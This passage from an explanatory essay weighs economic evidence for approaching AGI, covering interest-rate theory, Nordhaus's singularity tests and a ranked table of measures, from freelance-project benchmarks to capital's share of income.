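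Low rates are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because investors can be unsure whether AGI is coming. Suppose that AGI, if it came, would arrive in ten years and raise growth from 2% to 10% for everyone. The table shows the rate the simple theory predicts for a 30-year loan, given different chances of this happening.

| Chance of AGI in ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
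| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 20% chance of AGI adds only 0.6 percentage points to interest rates. Lenders would be poorer in a world without AGI and would value the repayment much more there, so that possibility has more influence on the rate they accept today. A change in government borrowing could easily have an effect of the same size, and so could the data centre boom, which increases the demand for loans whether or not AGI is coming.

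There are deeper objections to the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can take different forms. If AI gives people more of what they already have, an extra dollar will matter less to them later, as the theory assumes. But if it brings new products, such as a treatment that adds 20 healthy years to life, people might want to save as much as they can to buy them. Fear of disaster may not make people spend either, because those who see some chance of survival might save in case they survive.

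*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives a different reason to expect higher rates. In its model, AI takes over work that people did, and households that own more wealth when AI arrives control more of its labour. Households therefore compete for wealth beforehand, and accept lower returns on productive capital to get it. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. A rise that large would be a much clearer signal, but it depends on people believing that wealth will determine their share of AI's labour.

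Later evidence does not fit the basic prediction well. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average, including those on inflation-protected bonds. The theory implies that yields should have risen if the releases made AGI seem closer. Investors may have expected even better models, or they may not have been thinking about AGI when they traded bonds.

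### Nordhaus's signs of a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looks in the structure of the economy for early signs of a singularity, which he defines as a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply. Whether this happens depends on how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs, such as human labour.

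Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation in which the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because this elasticity is above 1, firms can keep replacing workers with increasingly effective machines. Capital's share of income slowly rises and growth speeds up, even though the rate of innovation never changes.

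The model predicts trends that economists can check, such as accelerating productivity growth and a rise in capital's share of income towards 100%. According to Overcoming Bias, the best estimates showed trends moving in the opposite direction to four of the six predictions in the 2015 version. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online forum thread about the version Nordhaus published in 2021, discusses seven tests. Five failed, and the other two suggested a singularity more than 100 years away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

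At least one of the results now looks different. Productivity growth was slowing when Nordhaus tested it, but it has since sped up in the United States, as the model predicts. Most of that improvement began before generative AI had spread, so the economy may have passed this test for an unrelated reason.

Signs that an economy was heading toward Nordhaus's singularity would also be very hard to see at first. Suppose capital's share of income starts at one third, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25, and effective capital per worker grows by 10% a year. Capital's share then rises by only 0.4 percentage points in the first year and takes 36 years to reach one half.

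AGI might not follow this gradual path. The model assumes that the elasticity stays the same, but a system that could suddenly do the work of most accountants would change how easily firms can replace accountants. Past trends in capital's share would not predict that change. If it happened, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, labour's share would drop sharply, but GDP would also grow fast enough to reveal the change without a subtler test.

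### Which measures would settle the argument soonest?

The table ranks the measures by how useful they would be over the next few years, considering both speed and reliability. The last column gives a result that should make Ben think AGI is closer.

| Measure | How early would it move? | How reliable is it? | A result that should change Ben's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Whole projects, as in the Remote Labor Index | Before firms adopt the AI | Fairly, if people do the judging | Clients would accept most projects, at less than a freelancer's price |
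| 2. Blind hiring trials | Before wide adoption, but each takes months | Potentially the most reliable | Employers keep the agents in many different occupations |
| 3. Randomised trials with workers | As soon as workers have the model | Good for assistance, poor for replacement | Experts become several times faster at their own work |
| 4. Revenue | Once customers find uses | Moderate | Customers who joined a year ago keep spending much more |
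| 5. Short tasks, as in GDPval | Earliest of the direct tests | Poor now that scores are near the ceiling | High scores on tasks with missing information and changing instructions |
| 6. Company value | At any time | Weak | Value rises across many AI companies without a general stock boom |
| 7. Real interest rates | Possibly years ahead | Weak | Long-term rates jump with no change in inflation, debt or investment |
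| 8. Nordhaus's signs | Probably after growth has begun to rise | Better, but too late | Labour's share falls quickly while productivity accelerates |

Hiring trials would rank first if somebody ran them on a large scale. For now, the Remote Labor Index ranks ahead of them because it already has results from several generations of models, and testers can add a new model within weeks. Interest rates could in principle move before the other measures, but only if investors already know the answer Ana and Ben are looking for.

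Another advantage of the tests on paid work over GDP is that slow adoption can't explain a poor result, because the testers install the software, provide the files and pay for the computing. If the best agents still failed four fifths of the freelance projects at the end of 2028, Ana could not blame cautious managers or outdated statistics, and she should become more doubtful that AGI is near. She could still argue that AI might automate AI research first and learn to make advertising videos later, as Patel's new forecast allows. To test that, she and Ben would need projects from inside an AI laboratory, assessed by the same independent judges.
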